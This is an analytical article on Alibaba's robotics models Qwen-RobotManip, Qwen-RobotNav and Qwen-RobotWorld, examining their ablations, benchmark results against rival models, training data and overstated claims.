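Alibaba used experiments called ablations to find out which parts of Qwen-RobotManip matter, removing or replacing one part at a time, retraining the model and comparing the scores. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes several, many on the Hard setting of RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, where a model trained in plain simulated scenes has to work in messy ones. The table gives success rates in per cent.

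| Part | Test | Without it | With it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's pretraining as a whole | Clean2Rand Hard, joint control | 22.6 | 62.6 | 40.0 |
| Camera-relative movements | Clean2Rand Hard, end-effector control | 33.0 | 56.6 | 23.6 |
| Camera-relative movements | New tasks on a real ARX robot | 12.5 | 55.0 | 42.5 |
| Vision-language data | Clean2Rand Hard, joint control | 54.4 | 62.6 | 8.2 |
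| Re-rendered human video | Clean2Rand Hard, end-effector control | 54.7 | 58.7 | 4.0 |
| Recent history, with 10 steps | Clean2Rand Hard, joint control | 58.3 | 61.6 | 3.3 |

The gains overlap, so they can't be added together. Alibaba ran its ablations with less pretraining than the final model had, so many of the scores differ from the headline results.

### The backbone and the action module

Qwen-RobotManip has two main parts. Its backbone, the image-and-text model Qwen3.5-4B, converts the camera images and the instruction into long lists of numbers. A much smaller network, the action module, uses those lists to produce the movement.

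The action module starts from random noise and turns it into a movement in a few steps, a method called flow matching. In training, it receives a blend of noise ε and a recorded movement a,

x(t) = (1 − t)ε + t·a, with t between 0 and 1,

and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is running, the module starts at t = 0 and takes four equal steps in the direction it predicts. Suppose the right movement is 10 cm and the noise happens to be 2 cm. The direction is then 8, each step adds a quarter of it, and the value goes from 2 to 4, 6, 8 and finally 10. The real module does this for a whole sequence of movements at once and predicts a new direction at every step.

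Alibaba compared three ways of connecting the backbone to the part that generates movements. They scored 86.4, 87.0 and 87.5 on LIBERO-Plus, the tabletop test with seven kinds of change. Alibaba chose the third, which also needed the least computing, but the differences in score are small. It did not test another backbone or another way of generating movements.

Outside experiments suggest that the type of action module matters little. *StarVLA* compares four types on the same backbone and data. On RoboTwin Hard, the three that output continuous values scored between 88.3 and 88.8, and the one that picks from a fixed vocabulary of movements scored 83.2. The three continuous types differed more on a set of humanoid tasks, where they scored between 48.9 and 53.8.

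The backbone can matter more. In *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), three backbones went through identical robot pretraining. With the backbone fixed and only the action module trained, average success on LIBERO was 79.5%, 84.5% or 90.9%, depending on the backbone. Training the two weaker backbones as well brought them to about the level of the best fixed one. Alibaba trains its backbone along with the action module, so its choice of Qwen3.5 probably made less difference than that 11-point spread suggests.

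### One layout for every robot

Robots record their states and movements in different formats. One arm may have six joints and another seven, and some datasets store joint angles while others store gripper positions. Qwen-RobotManip puts all of this into one list of 80 numbers, in which each place has a fixed meaning:

- 29 places for each of two arms: 7 for joint positions, 9 for the position and orientation of the end-effector, 1 for the gripper opening and 12 for the joints of a robotic hand.
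- 22 spare places for other parts, such as a wheeled base.

The state of a single Franka arm with a gripper fills 7 + 9 + 1 = 17 places, and the other 63 stay at zero. During training, a mask excludes the empty places from the error calculation. Without the mask, training would partly go toward predicting zeros for arms that don't exist.

### Movements as the camera sees them

The shared layout doesn't solve every conflict, because two robots can record the same visible motion with different numbers. Suppose robots A and B face each other across a table, and a camera films from behind A. Each robot measures movement from its own base, with x pointing forward, y to its left and z up. Both push a cup 10 cm towards the right of the picture. This is A's right but B's left, so A records (0, −10, 0) and B records (0, 10, 0). A model trained on both would get opposite labels for almost the same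 motion, and the average of those labels is no movement.

Qwen-RobotManip converts both into the camera's axes, with x pointing right in the picture, y down and z away from the camera. A movement (x, y, z) becomes (−y, −z, x) for A and (y, −z, −x) for B, so both robots' movements now have the same label, (10, 0, 0). In general, if R is the rotation from the robot's axes to the camera's, a displacement d becomes Rd and a turn Q becomes RQR⁻¹. Where the camera's position or optical properties are unknown, a flag switches the model to movements relative to the robot's base.

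With end-effector control, this change raised the RoboTwin-Clean2Rand score from 49.0 to 72.5 in plain scenes and from 33.0 to 56.6 on Hard. Without it, the score on RoboTwin-IF, Alibaba's instruction-following test, fell from 71.6 to 35.0.

It is less clear how much camera-relative movements contributed to the headline score of 69.4 on Clean2Rand Hard, because that result used joint control. Yuan and colleagues report that the full design also scored highest with joint control, at 50.2. But in another experiment, a version without camera-relative movements scored 54.2 with joint control on the same test. The two experiments used different training, so the higher score doesn't show that camera-relative movements hurt, but it leaves their benefit for joint control uncertain.

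Xiaomi and the University of Macau also made a similar approach work across robots, using a model described in *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026). The model predicts how two points, the wrist and the centre of the grasp, move relative to the camera, and a second network turns this into commands for the robot. When ARX arms replaced the original arms in RoboTwin, the model succeeded in 35.0% of trials without retraining. Qwen's rate with ARX arms on RoboTwin-XE was 42.9%, though the two tests may differ in difficulty.

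The Xiaomi model scored 82.0 overall on LIBERO-Plus, but only 51.2 when the camera moved, compared with 87.2 for Qwen's Base version. Describing movements relative to the camera evidently doesn't make a model robust to a moved camera, and Qwen's strength there probably comes more from its training data.

### The scaling experiment

The title of Alibaba's report claims that "alignment unlocks scale". Alignment here means giving data from different robots a consistent form. To test the claim, Yuan and colleagues pretrained three designs on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, with each smaller set contained in the next. The first was the full design. The second kept the 80-number layout but dropped camera-relative movements. The third joined each robot's raw numbers end to end and filled the remaining places with zeros.

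The first test measured how far the predicted movements were from recorded ones on 154 tasks absent from all the training sets. For the first two designs, the error fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 1% to 10% of the data therefore helped about as much as going from 10% to 100%, and another gain of that size would take about ten times the full dataset. The third design's errors for end-effector movements were much higher and did not fall steadily with more data.

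After fine-tuning on plain RoboTwin scenes, the full design's success rate on Clean2Rand Hard rose steadily with more pretraining data, reaching 50.2% with joint control and 56.6% with end-effector control. The other two designs improved less consistently. None of the three showed a clear upward trend in plain scenes.

The results support a narrower claim than Alibaba Cloud's conclusion that alignment is the prerequisite for scale. With the shared layout alone, prediction errors fell steadily. Adding camera-relative movements lowered them further and made success rates on changed scenes rise more reliably. Each curve has only six points, and if each point is a single training run, some of the unevenness in the weaker designs could be due to chance.

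There is also some evidence against a strict prerequisite. *StarVLA* trained one model on four benchmarks together, merely padding actions from different robots with zeros. The model did about as well as separate models on LIBERO and RoboTwin, and better on the humanoid tasks (57.3% vs. 53.8%). But these were in-distribution tests with demonstrations of every task, so the model had less need to transfer skills between robots. In the same paper, robot pretraining on mixed data sometimes made transfer between robots worse, which fits Alibaba's argument.

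### Moving skills to a real ARX robot

In the most striking ablation, run on real hardware, Alibaba fine-tuned one model on 6,000 demonstrations from its ALOHA robot and 130 from a two-armed ARX robot. It then tested the ARX on four tasks with no ARX demonstrations, so the robot had to use skills from the ALOHA data. The table gives successes out of ten.

| Task | Full design | Without camera-relative movements | Without the shared layout |
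|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two plates | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack blocks | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Put fruit on the pink plate | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Collect paper balls in a bucket | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Success rate** | **55.0%** | **12.5%** | **7.5%** |

The 95% Wilson intervals are 40% to 69% for the full design and 5% to 26% for the version without camera-relative movements, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect depends on the task. On the fruit task, the difference between seven successes and five could easily be luck. On the other three tasks, the full design succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, while the reduced versions never succeeded.

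The test provides little evidence about the shared layout on its own, because the two reduced versions differ by only two successes in 40 trials and the worse one seems to lack both features. The 55% result shows that Alibaba's design choices matter for Alibaba's model, but the test included no rival models, so it is unclear how π0.5 would have done with the same demonstrations.

### What recent history adds, and what it costs

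The Context version receives a history of camera images, joint positions and the movements the robot then made. The model can use this history to work out how the arm it controls behaves, such as how quickly it moves, without further training.

Robot movements change gradually, so a model can get a low training error by copying the latest movement. Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained on the most recent history did this and then failed at the tasks. They therefore drew the history from a random point in the trial during training, and supplied the most recent history only when the robot was running.

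They tested the feature on an early version of the model, using Clean2Rand with joint control:

| Version | Steps from noise to movement | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without history | 4 | 73.4 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| With history | 4 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 63.3 |
| With history | 10 | 80.1 | 61.6 | 70.9 |
| With history | 20 | 79.8 | 62.1 | 71.0 |

With four steps, history made the results worse and the robot's motion jittery. Yuan and colleagues explain that history makes the range of possible movements more complicated, so the action module needs smaller steps to follow it. In the one-number example above, the direction stayed at 8, and four steps were plenty. If the direction changes along the way, large steps miss the target. Ten steps fixed the problem, and twenty gave almost no further improvement.

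The table doesn't include the version without history at ten steps. Yuan and colleagues say four steps are enough for that version, but they give no score to support this. Some of the five-point gain in the average could come from the extra steps, which also require the action module to run two and a half times as often for each sequence of movements.

Another practical drawback of the Context version is that it can be slow to start moving. At the start of a trial there is no history, so the model receives zeros instead. It tends to treat these as a robot standing still, and pauses before it moves. For jobs that need a quick response, the Base version may be the better choice even where its benchmark score is lower.

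(A simpler way to tell the model about its robot also helped. Adding the robot's name, the camera's frame rate and the expected length of the trial to the instruction raised the average from 62.7 to 65.9.)

### Where the 38,100 hours came from

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations | 11,420 | 30% |
| Videos of human hands | 1,933 | 5% |
| The same videos, re-rendered with robot arms | 24,808 | 65% |

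The advertised total overstates the amount of distinct training data. The 24,808 hours are about 13 copies of the same human activity, each with a different robot drawn in. Without the copies, the total is about 13,350 hours. More than 3,600 hours of the robot demonstrations come from a simulator, which leaves roughly 7,800 hours from real robots, or a fifth of the advertised total.

To make a copy, Alibaba's software first tracks the hand. It treats the thumb as one side of a gripper and a weighted mix of the index and middle fingertips as the other. The gripper opens as wide as the distance between the two, with its centre midway between them. The software then erases the hand, fills in the background, and searches for a base position from which the robot can reach the whole motion. It then draws the arm into the video, hiding any part that would be behind an object. It repeats this for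 15 types of two-armed robot. Because people move faster than robots under remote control, Alibaba also slows the motions by factors of about 1.7 to 4.

To measure the benefit, Yuan and colleagues trained three models for the same number of steps. One learned only from robot data. In the other two, human video made up 30% of the training mix, in its original form for one model and re-rendered for the other.

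| Training data | Clean2Rand Easy | Clean2Rand Hard | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-Plus, camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 72.9 | 54.7 | 87.1 | 72.8 |
| Robot and original human video | 73.4 | 55.0 | 88.4 | 77.7 |
| Robot and re-rendered video | 74.2 | 58.7 | 89.0 | 80.0 |

On Clean2Rand Hard, nearly all of the four-point gain came from re-rendering. On LIBERO-Plus, the original video accounted for 1.3 points of the 1.9-point gain, and drawing in the robots added the other 0.6. The camera category improved most, probably because people film themselves from many more angles than laboratories film their robots.

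These gains are modest, given that human video makes up two thirds of the data. Even the model trained only on robot data scored above π0.5, which had 47.9 on Clean2Rand Hard and 84.4 on LIBERO-Plus in Alibaba's tables. Human video therefore cannot fully explain Qwen's lead over π0.5 on these tests.

### Keeping the backbone's general knowledge

A model trained only on robot movements can lose some of its backbone's image and language abilities. To prevent this, Alibaba reserved a tenth of the pretraining mix for about 28 million image-and-text examples. Some are ordinary questions about pictures, charts or documents. Others are closer to the robot's work, such as describing a scene, judging a task's progress and naming the next action.

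Leaving these examples out lowered the score on Clean2Rand Hard from 62.6 to 54.4 and on RoboTwin-IF from 71.6 to 64.6, but on LIBERO-Plus by only 1.2 points. The drop on Clean2Rand Hard is about twice the gain from re-rendered video, although the two experiments used different control modes. Alibaba did not test the general examples separately from the robot-related ones, so it is unclear which kind helped.

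Keeping the image-and-text examples during fine-tuning helped too. It raised the Base version's score from 90.1 to 91.4 on LIBERO-Plus, matching the Context version's headline score, and from 86.9 to 93.9 on reworded instructions. Alibaba left this better recipe out of its main comparisons.

### Small differences and missing comparisons

The Base version has two LIBERO-Plus totals, 89.0 and 90.1. That 1.1-point gap is larger than the 0.6-point gain from re-rendering and most of the differences between the three ways of connecting the backbone, so gains that small don't show that the design choices helped. Scores for single categories are even less reliable. The model with re-rendered video also totals 89.0, but it scores 80.0 with a moved camera and 80.2 with a changed starting pose, compared with 87.2 and 75.5 for the main Base version.

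The larger effects on Clean2Rand are more reliable. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a study of how to prepare backbones for robot work, used 100 trials for each of RoboTwin's 50 tasks. If Alibaba did the same, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1 point, so gains of 4 and 8 points are too large to attribute to chance variation in the trials. A second training run might still give a different result.

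Every ablation compares Qwen with a weaker version of Qwen, so these experiments cannot show whether a rival would match it with the same data or backbone. Nobody has trained π0.5 on Alibaba's 38,100 hours of data, or Qwen's design on Physical Intelligence's data.

*Beyond Data Scaling* gives some reason to think a rival could catch up considerably. It changed only the backbone's weights, through extra training on open robot data, and kept the action module, fine-tuning data and training budget the same. The extra training raised the LIBERO-Plus score from 75.0 to 82.6 and the score in plain RoboTwin scenes from 61.7 to 80.5. The same study lists π0.5 at 60.2 in plain scenes after fine-tuning on plain demonstrations, while Alibaba's table lists it at 73.1. That 13-point gap is larger than the measured effect of either human video or vision-language data.

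Outsiders could settle part of this by fine-tuning Qwen-RobotManip under the same conditions as its rivals. The technical report announced a release, but Alibaba had no plan to release the weights, according to its GitHub page as quoted in reading notes on the Fontaine blog in August 2026.

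## Navigation, target tracking and driving: Qwen-RobotNav

Alibaba ran Qwen-RobotNav on 13 benchmarks. The model did best on those that test how well a model follows route directions, where it beat every rival in Alibaba's tables. But a month after the launch, a model from the French company Mistral overtook it on one of the two main tests.

Alibaba sums up the results as "state-of-the-art or competitive", which does not separate the first places from the rest. Its own tables divide them as follows:

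- First on success rate: R2R, RxR, VLNVerse and VLN-PE, which all test route directions, and MP3D object search.
- First as part of a larger system: the question-answering tests HM-EQA, MT-EQA and EXPRESS-Bench.
- First on some measures only, or with a caveat: HM3D and HM3D-OVON object search, EVT-Bench tracking and NAVSIM driving.
- Last: AlpaSim driving.

### How much the model remembers

Qwen-RobotNav is Qwen3-VL, a general image-and-text model from Alibaba, with a small extra network that outputs the eight waypoints of the path. A long walk produces more images than the model can process. The program that calls the model therefore sets a budget of visual tokens, the small pieces into which the model divides an image. It also sets γ, which controls how strongly the budget favours recent images. An image that gets few tokens shrinks to a low resolution. If the model keeps n moments from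 the walk, numbered from t = 0 (the oldest) to t = n − 1 (the newest), each has the weight

w(t) = exp(γt / (n − 1))

With γ = 2 and five moments, the weights from oldest to newest are 1, 1.65, 2.72, 4.48 and 7.39, so the newest moment has 43% of the total. Each camera also has its own weight. In Alibaba's example, the front camera has a weight of 2 and the rear camera 0.5, so the newest front image has nearly 30 times the weight of the oldest rear image. A minimum and a maximum number of tokens per image then narrow these gaps.

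The best setting depends on the task. A robot following a person needs the last few images, while a robot looking for a mug has to remember which rooms it has already searched. Alibaba randomly varied the settings during training so that one model could work with any of them.

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* contrasts this with NavFoM, an earlier navigation model that it says samples past images uniformly. That description seems wrong. *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probability of NavFoM keeping an image falls exponentially with the image's age. The new feature in Qwen-RobotNav is that the caller can change the weighting during a task.

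There is little evidence on how much this control helps. On 500 R2R routes, raising the budget from 2,048 to 4,608 tokens increased the success rate from 70.8% to 74.6%. But Alibaba tested this only on route directions, so the result doesn't show that different tasks need different settings.

### Following directions: R2R and RxR

R2R gives the robot short written directions through an unfamiliar building, and RxR gives longer ones. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal.

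Success weighted by path length (SPL) penalizes detours. A successful run scores the shortest path length divided by the length of the path taken, and a failed run scores zero. A robot that walks 10 metres to a goal 8 metres away scores 0.8. Each entry below gives the success rate and then SPL, both as percentages.

| Model | Cameras | R2R | RxR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav, 8B | Several | 72.1 / 66.6 | 76.5 / 65.7 |
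| Qwen-RobotNav, 4B | Several | 69.5 / 63.6 | 75.2 / 65.0 |
| OmniNav | Several | 69.5 / 66.1 | 73.6 / 62.0 |
| AstraNav-World | Several | 67.9 / 65.4 | 72.9 / 61.5 |
| ABot-N0 | Several | 66.4 / 63.9 | 69.3 / 60.0 |
| NavFoM | Several | 61.7 / 55.3 | 64.4 / 56.2 |
| Qwen-RobotNav, 8B | One | 65.7 / 59.6 | 73.4 / 63.5 |
| Qwen-RobotNav, 4B | One | 66.9 / 60.5 | 71.3 / 61.5 |
| DualVLN | One | 64.3 / 58.5 | 61.4 / 51.8 |
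| *Published in July 2026* | | | |
| Robostral Navigate | One | 77.4 / 74.2 | 75.1 / 68.7 |
| ABot-N1 | Several | 70.9 / 67.5 | 73.9 / 63.9 |

(4B and 8B are the two sizes of Qwen-RobotNav, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.)

Alibaba stresses Qwen-RobotNav's leads over NavFoM, which are 10.4 percentage points on R2R and 12.1 on RxR. The leads over OmniNav are much smaller, at 2.6 and 2.9 points. If each test has about 2,000 routes, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.4 points. On that assumption, the leads over OmniNav are probably real, but chance could explain a good part of them.

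Alibaba's single-camera comparison leaves out a strong rival, CorrectNav. *ABot-N1* (Gong, Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists CorrectNav at 65.1% on R2R and 69.3% on RxR. Including it cuts Qwen's best single-camera lead from 12.0 points to 4.1 on RxR and from 2.6 points to 1.8 on R2R. On R2R, CorrectNav takes more direct paths, with an SPL of 62.3 against Qwen's 60.5.

Mistral's model is a stronger rival. *Robostral Navigate* (Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi, Tibi and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% on R2R with a single camera, 5.3 points above Qwen's score with several cameras. Mistral's model and the larger Qwen model both have 8 billion parameters, so size does not explain the gap. Mistral trained its model on 2.4 million simulated journeys, then trained it further by trial and error in the simulator, rewarding it for ending close to the goal. This second stage raised its R2R score from 73.4%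 to 77.4%, but even the earlier score was above Qwen's.

In the test, the simulator's route finder steered the robot between Robostral Navigate's waypoints, which may have helped the model by preventing some collisions. On RxR, Qwen's success rate is still 1.4 points higher, but Mistral tested only the English directions, and it is unclear whether Alibaba did the same.

The ABot-N1 paper also claims a new best result on R2R, at 70.9%. Its table includes the smaller Qwen model, which scored 69.5%, but omits the larger one, which scored 72.1%. The paper attributes Qwen's higher RxR score to training on much more RxR data.

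Qwen also came first on two tests with more realistic movement. On VLNVerse, the 8B model succeeded in 63.8% of runs with detailed directions and 46.6% with vague ones, compared with 51.6% and 38.0% for NavFoM. On VLN-PE, Qwen succeeded in 65.5% of runs, compared with 60.4% for InternVLA-N1. However, Qwen's robot fell over in about 4% of VLN-PE runs, roughly nine times as often as InternVLA-N1's. Alibaba lists the falls in its table but does not discuss them.

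### Searching for objects

In object search, the robot receives only the name of an object, such as a sofa, and has to explore until it finds one. Alibaba's headline result is 75.6% on HM3D, from the 4B model. Uni-NaVid, the best rival in Alibaba's table, scores 73.7%.

Qwen was tested on version 2 of the benchmark, which has 216 scenes and revised object labels, while its rivals were tested on version 1, which has 120 scenes. Version 2 may be harder, as Alibaba says, but better labels could also make it easier by removing wrong answers. The table has no rival scores on version 2, so it cannot show that Qwen leads on it. Uni-NaVid also took shorter routes, with an SPL of 37.1 against Qwen's 30.6.

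The comparison on MP3D is clearer. The 4B model found the object in 52.2% of runs, compared with 46.6% for CogNav, the best rival. CogNav also had depth or position sensors, while Qwen had only ordinary camera images.

HM3D-OVON uses a much wider range of object names. Its three parts cover categories from the benchmark's training set, new synonyms for those categories, and entirely different categories. Each entry lists the success rate, then SPL.

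| Model | Known categories | Synonyms | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav, 4B | 57.7 / 24.4 | 60.1 / 25.1 | 53.1 / 20.9 |
| Qwen-RobotNav, 8B | 56.1 / 28.5 | 57.8 / 28.8 | 51.2 / 24.0 |
| ABot-N0 | 55.3 / 32.1 | 55.4 / 33.2 | 54.0 / 30.5 |
| MTU3D | 55.0 / 23.6 | 45.0 / 14.7 | 40.8 / 12.1 |
| NavFoM | 40.1 / 27.1 | 45.4 / 32.6 | 45.2 / 31.9 |

Qwen leads on the first two parts and ABot-N0 on the third. Qwen's success rates are more impressive because it used one camera here, while ABot-N0 used three. NavFoM was also at a disadvantage, because its developers tested it zero-shot, while Alibaba's training data included object labels from HM3D-OVON.

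Qwen's low SPL follows from its training. Alibaba's software reduced each floor plan to a network of lines through the middle of the open space, then generated routes that took random branches and turned back at dead ends. This teaches the model to search thoroughly, room by room, but its routes are longer. Someone who wants a robot to fetch things quickly might prefer ABot-N0.

(ABot-N1's reported 84.9% on a version of this test is not comparable. Its developers start each run at a point where the object is already visible, which removes most of the search.)

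### Following a person

In EVT-Bench, a robot must follow one described person, such as a man in a blue T-shirt, through a building. *ABot-N0* (AMAP CV Lab, 2026) defines the benchmark's two main measures. The tracking rate is the share of time steps in which the person stays in view and at a suitable distance. The success rate is the share of runs in which the robot follows the person to the end without losing them. If a robot follows someone for 95 of 100 steps and then loses them, its tracking rate for that run is 95%, but the run counts as a failure.

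| Model | Tracking rate | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav, 4B | 90.0 | 77.4 | 6.40 |
| Qwen-RobotNav, 8B | 89.7 | 78.6 | 5.70 |
| ABot-N0 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 8.54 |
| TrackVLA++ | 81.0 | 86.0 | 2.10 |
| NavFoM | 80.5 | 85.0 | Not given |
| TrackVLA | 78.6 | 85.1 | 1.65 |
| ABot-N1 (July 2026) | 89.8 | 90.1 | 4.27 |

Qwen ranks first on tracking rate, the metric Alibaba uses in its headline. On success rate, both Qwen models are behind ABot-N0, NavFoM and the two TrackVLA models, which specialize in following people. The better Qwen model is 8.3 points behind ABot-N0.

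Alibaba suggests that the rivals were specially optimized for tracking and that Qwen is more cautious about declaring success, but neither explanation is convincing. ABot-N0 is a general navigation model that does five kinds of task, and NavFoM reached 85.0% after training on about 0.9 million tracking samples, fewer than Qwen's 1.5 million. Under ABot-N0's definition, success also depends on following the person throughout, not on the model declaring success.

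On the single-target part of EVT-Bench, which is the easiest, ABot-N1 now nearly matches Qwen's tracking rate and beats Qwen's best success rate by 11.5 points. Alibaba has not published Qwen scores for the harder parts. ABot-N1's developers report success rates there of 67.4% when similar-looking people are nearby and 70.0% when the target is often hidden from view.

### Driving: NAVSIM and AlpaSim

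In NAVSIM, the model plans a few seconds of a car's path from recorded traffic scenes. The result is a PDM score, or PDMS, which combines five parts:

- NC: no collisions for which the car is at fault.
- DAC: staying within the drivable area.
- TTC: keeping enough time before a possible collision.
- EP: progress along the route.
- C: comfort.

For each scene, the formula is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

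The rest of the score is multiplied by NC and DAC, so a plan that leaves the road scores zero however smooth it is. The human driver in Alibaba's table scores 100 for NC, DAC and TTC, 87.5 for progress and 99.9 for comfort. That gives (500 + 437.5 + 199.8) / 12 = 94.8, which matches the table.

| Model | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
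| Qwen-RobotNav, 4B | 99.8 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 84.4 | 91.4 |
| ReflectDrive | 97.7 | 99.3 | 93.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 |
| Qwen-RobotNav, 8B | 99.8 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 90.9 |
| ReCogDrive | 97.9 | 97.3 | 94.9 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
| GoalFlow | 98.4 | 98.3 | 94.6 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| AutoVLA | 98.4 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| NavFoM | 97.7 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 79.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen-RobotNav, 4B, without past path | 96.4 | 90.9 | 89.0 | 75.2 | 79.5 |

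Qwen leads ReflectDrive, a specialist driving model, by 0.3 points. That is smaller than the 0.5-point difference between Qwen's two sizes, so Qwen and ReflectDrive are practically level. Qwen is better at avoiding collisions, while ReflectDrive makes more progress and leaves the drivable area less often.

The 91.4 score also depends on the car's true path over the previous three frames, which Alibaba gave the model as an extra input. This is fair, since a real car knows where it has just been, but without that input the score drops to 79.5, below every full driving model in the table. Much of Qwen's result therefore comes from sensibly continuing the car's recent motion rather than from understanding the camera images.

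AlpaSim is a harder test because the model drives continuously, so its earlier mistakes affect the rest of the drive. Over 920 scenarios, the 8B model scored 0.17 and the 4B model scored 0.15. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 scored 0.72 with 10 billion parameters and 0.35 with half a billion. The larger Qwen model left the road in 27% of scenarios and had a close encounter that was its own fault in 22%. For the larger Alpamayo-R1, the rates were 16% and 4%.

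Alibaba tested Qwen-RobotNav zero-shot here, while Nvidia built Alpamayo-R1 for this kind of driving and developed AlpaSim. The comparison therefore favors Alpamayo-R1, but it shows that a high NAVSIM score does not mean Qwen-RobotNav can drive a car.

### Answering questions about a building

In HM-EQA, MT-EQA and EXPRESS-Bench, the robot must explore to answer a question, such as whether someone left an umbrella in a café. The separate planning model, Qwen3.6-Plus, splits the question into smaller goals and sends each one to Qwen-RobotNav with a task type and memory settings. After the robot moves, the software returns a short summary and a few key images. The planner keeps a notebook of searched areas, can call separate object-detection tools, and then gives the answer.

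In the table, the HM-EQA and MT-EQA entries give accuracy in per cent, followed by a normalized number of steps, where lower is better. The EXPRESS-Bench entries give a language model's grade for the answers, followed by an exploration score, where higher is better.

| System | HM-EQA | MT-EQA | EXPRESS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus with RobotNav | 76.7 / 0.15 | 54.4 / 0.19 | 79.3 / 34.0 |
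| Qwen3.5-Plus with RobotNav | 74.1 / 0.17 | 52.1 / 0.22 | 77.7 / 31.7 |
| FAST-EQA | 69.2 / 0.65 | 50.5 / 0.52 | 68.7 / 29.3 |
| Graph-EQA | 63.5 / 0.20 | 45.6 / 0.45 | Not given |
| Memory-EQA | 61.4 / 0.40 | 43.1 / 0.41 | Not given |
| Explore-EQA | 58.4 / 0.52 | 36.2 / 0.64 | Not given |
| Fine-EQA | 56.0 / 0.54 | Not given | 64.0 / 25.6 |

The two Qwen rows differ only in the planner. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Qwen3.6-Plus accounts for 2.6 points of the system's 7.5-point lead over FAST-EQA on HM-EQA, and 2.3 points of its 3.9-point lead on MT-EQA. The rest of the lead could come from the planner, the notebook, the extra tools or Qwen-RobotNav. Alibaba would have to run the same planner with a different navigation model to separate these contributions, and its table has no such test.

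Alibaba also advertises 77% fewer navigation steps, based on comparing its 0.15 on HM-EQA with FAST-EQA's 0.65, the highest in the table. Compared with Graph-EQA's 0.20, the reduction is 25%.

### Model size, cameras and training data

| Model | Underlying model | Cameras for R2R and RxR | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav | Qwen3-VL, 4B or 8B | One, or several | 15.6 million samples, 85% navigation |
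| NavFoM | Qwen2, 7B | One or four | 12.7 million samples, 63% navigation |
| ABot-N0 | Qwen3, 4B | Three | 16.9 million journeys and 5.0 million reasoning samples |
| ABot-N1 | A 4B planner and a 2B controller | Three | 30 million samples |
| Robostral Navigate | An 8B image-and-text model | One | 2.4 million journeys |

Model size and training data explain little of the ranking. Robostral Navigate has the highest R2R score, even though it uses one camera and was trained on the fewest journeys, although each journey can supply many training examples. ABot-N0 was trained on more data than Qwen-RobotNav but scored lower.

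Sample counts can also mislead, because Qwen's 5.6 million samples of route directions come from only about 30,000 original routes. Alibaba cut each route into many steps, reworded the directions and used an image editor to make the simulated pictures look more realistic. NavFoM had about 2.9 million samples from the same two benchmarks, so Qwen trained on nearly twice as many for the tests where its lead over NavFoM is largest. Even so, Alibaba trained the 8B model in 2,816 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 4,032 hours for NavFoM.

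Using several cameras instead of one raised the 8B Qwen-RobotNav model's success rate by 6.4 points on R2R and 3.1 points on RxR.

The 8B version did better on R2R and RxR with several cameras, but the 4B version did better on all three object-search tests and on NAVSIM. Alibaba's best-known figures therefore come from both models, with 72.1% and 76.5% from the 8B and 75.6%, 90.0% and 91.4 from the 4B. As with Qwen-RobotManip, no single downloadable model achieves all of these scores.

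Alibaba also ran Qwen-RobotNav on a four-legged Unitree robot, which walked 21.78 metres through an unfamiliar exhibition hall by following written directions. The report describes individual runs like this one and gives no success rate for real robots.

### Who made the rival models

ABot-N0 comes from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service, so part of the comparison is between two Alibaba teams. *ABot-N0* lists contact addresses at alibaba-inc.com.

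The reference lists in *Robostral Navigate* and *ABot-N1* show that OmniNav and AstraNav-World share several authors with the ABot models, including Zedong Chu, a project lead on ABot-N1. Alibaba's reference list credits OmniNav and AstraNav-World to a different group, apparently by mistake. NavFoM came from Peking University, the robotics company Galbot and others, but two of its authors, Jiazhao Zhang and Gengze Zhou, later led Qwen-RobotNav.

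All four multi-camera rivals in Alibaba's R2R and RxR table therefore have ties to Alibaba or to Qwen-RobotNav's developers. The scores for NavFoM and ABot-N0 match those in their developers' papers, so Alibaba did not understate them. But Qwen placed first on these two tests against only a small group of related models, and Mistral's result shows that an outside laboratory could do better on R2R.

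Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence have no models in Alibaba's navigation and driving tables, or in the comparisons that accompany ABot-N1 and Robostral Navigate. Nvidia's entries are research models rather than GR00T or Cosmos. Its researchers helped develop NaVILA, which scored 54.0% on R2R and 49.3% on RxR with one camera, well below Qwen. They also worked on Hydra-NeXt, which scored 88.6 on NAVSIM, 2.8 points behind Qwen's best. Nvidia is ahead of Qwen only on AlpaSim, with Alpamayo-R1.

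## Predicting video of robot actions: Qwen-RobotWorld

Alibaba tested Qwen-RobotWorld on four benchmarks for generated video. The model came first on EWMBench and DreamGen Bench, third on WorldModelBench and fourth on PBench. On the last two, Alibaba claims only that it beat every open-source model, which it did by 0.05 points out of 10 on WorldModelBench and 0.002 out of 1 on PBench.

### From a picture and a sentence to a video

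Given an image of the current scene and a written instruction, such as cleaning a whiteboard with a blue eraser, Qwen-RobotWorld generates a video of the robot doing it. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* describes three parts:

- An encoder turns the instruction into numbers. This is Qwen2.5-VL, an existing image-and-text model with 7 billion parameters, which Alibaba kept frozen (unchanged) during training.
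- A small network compresses video frames and later restores them.
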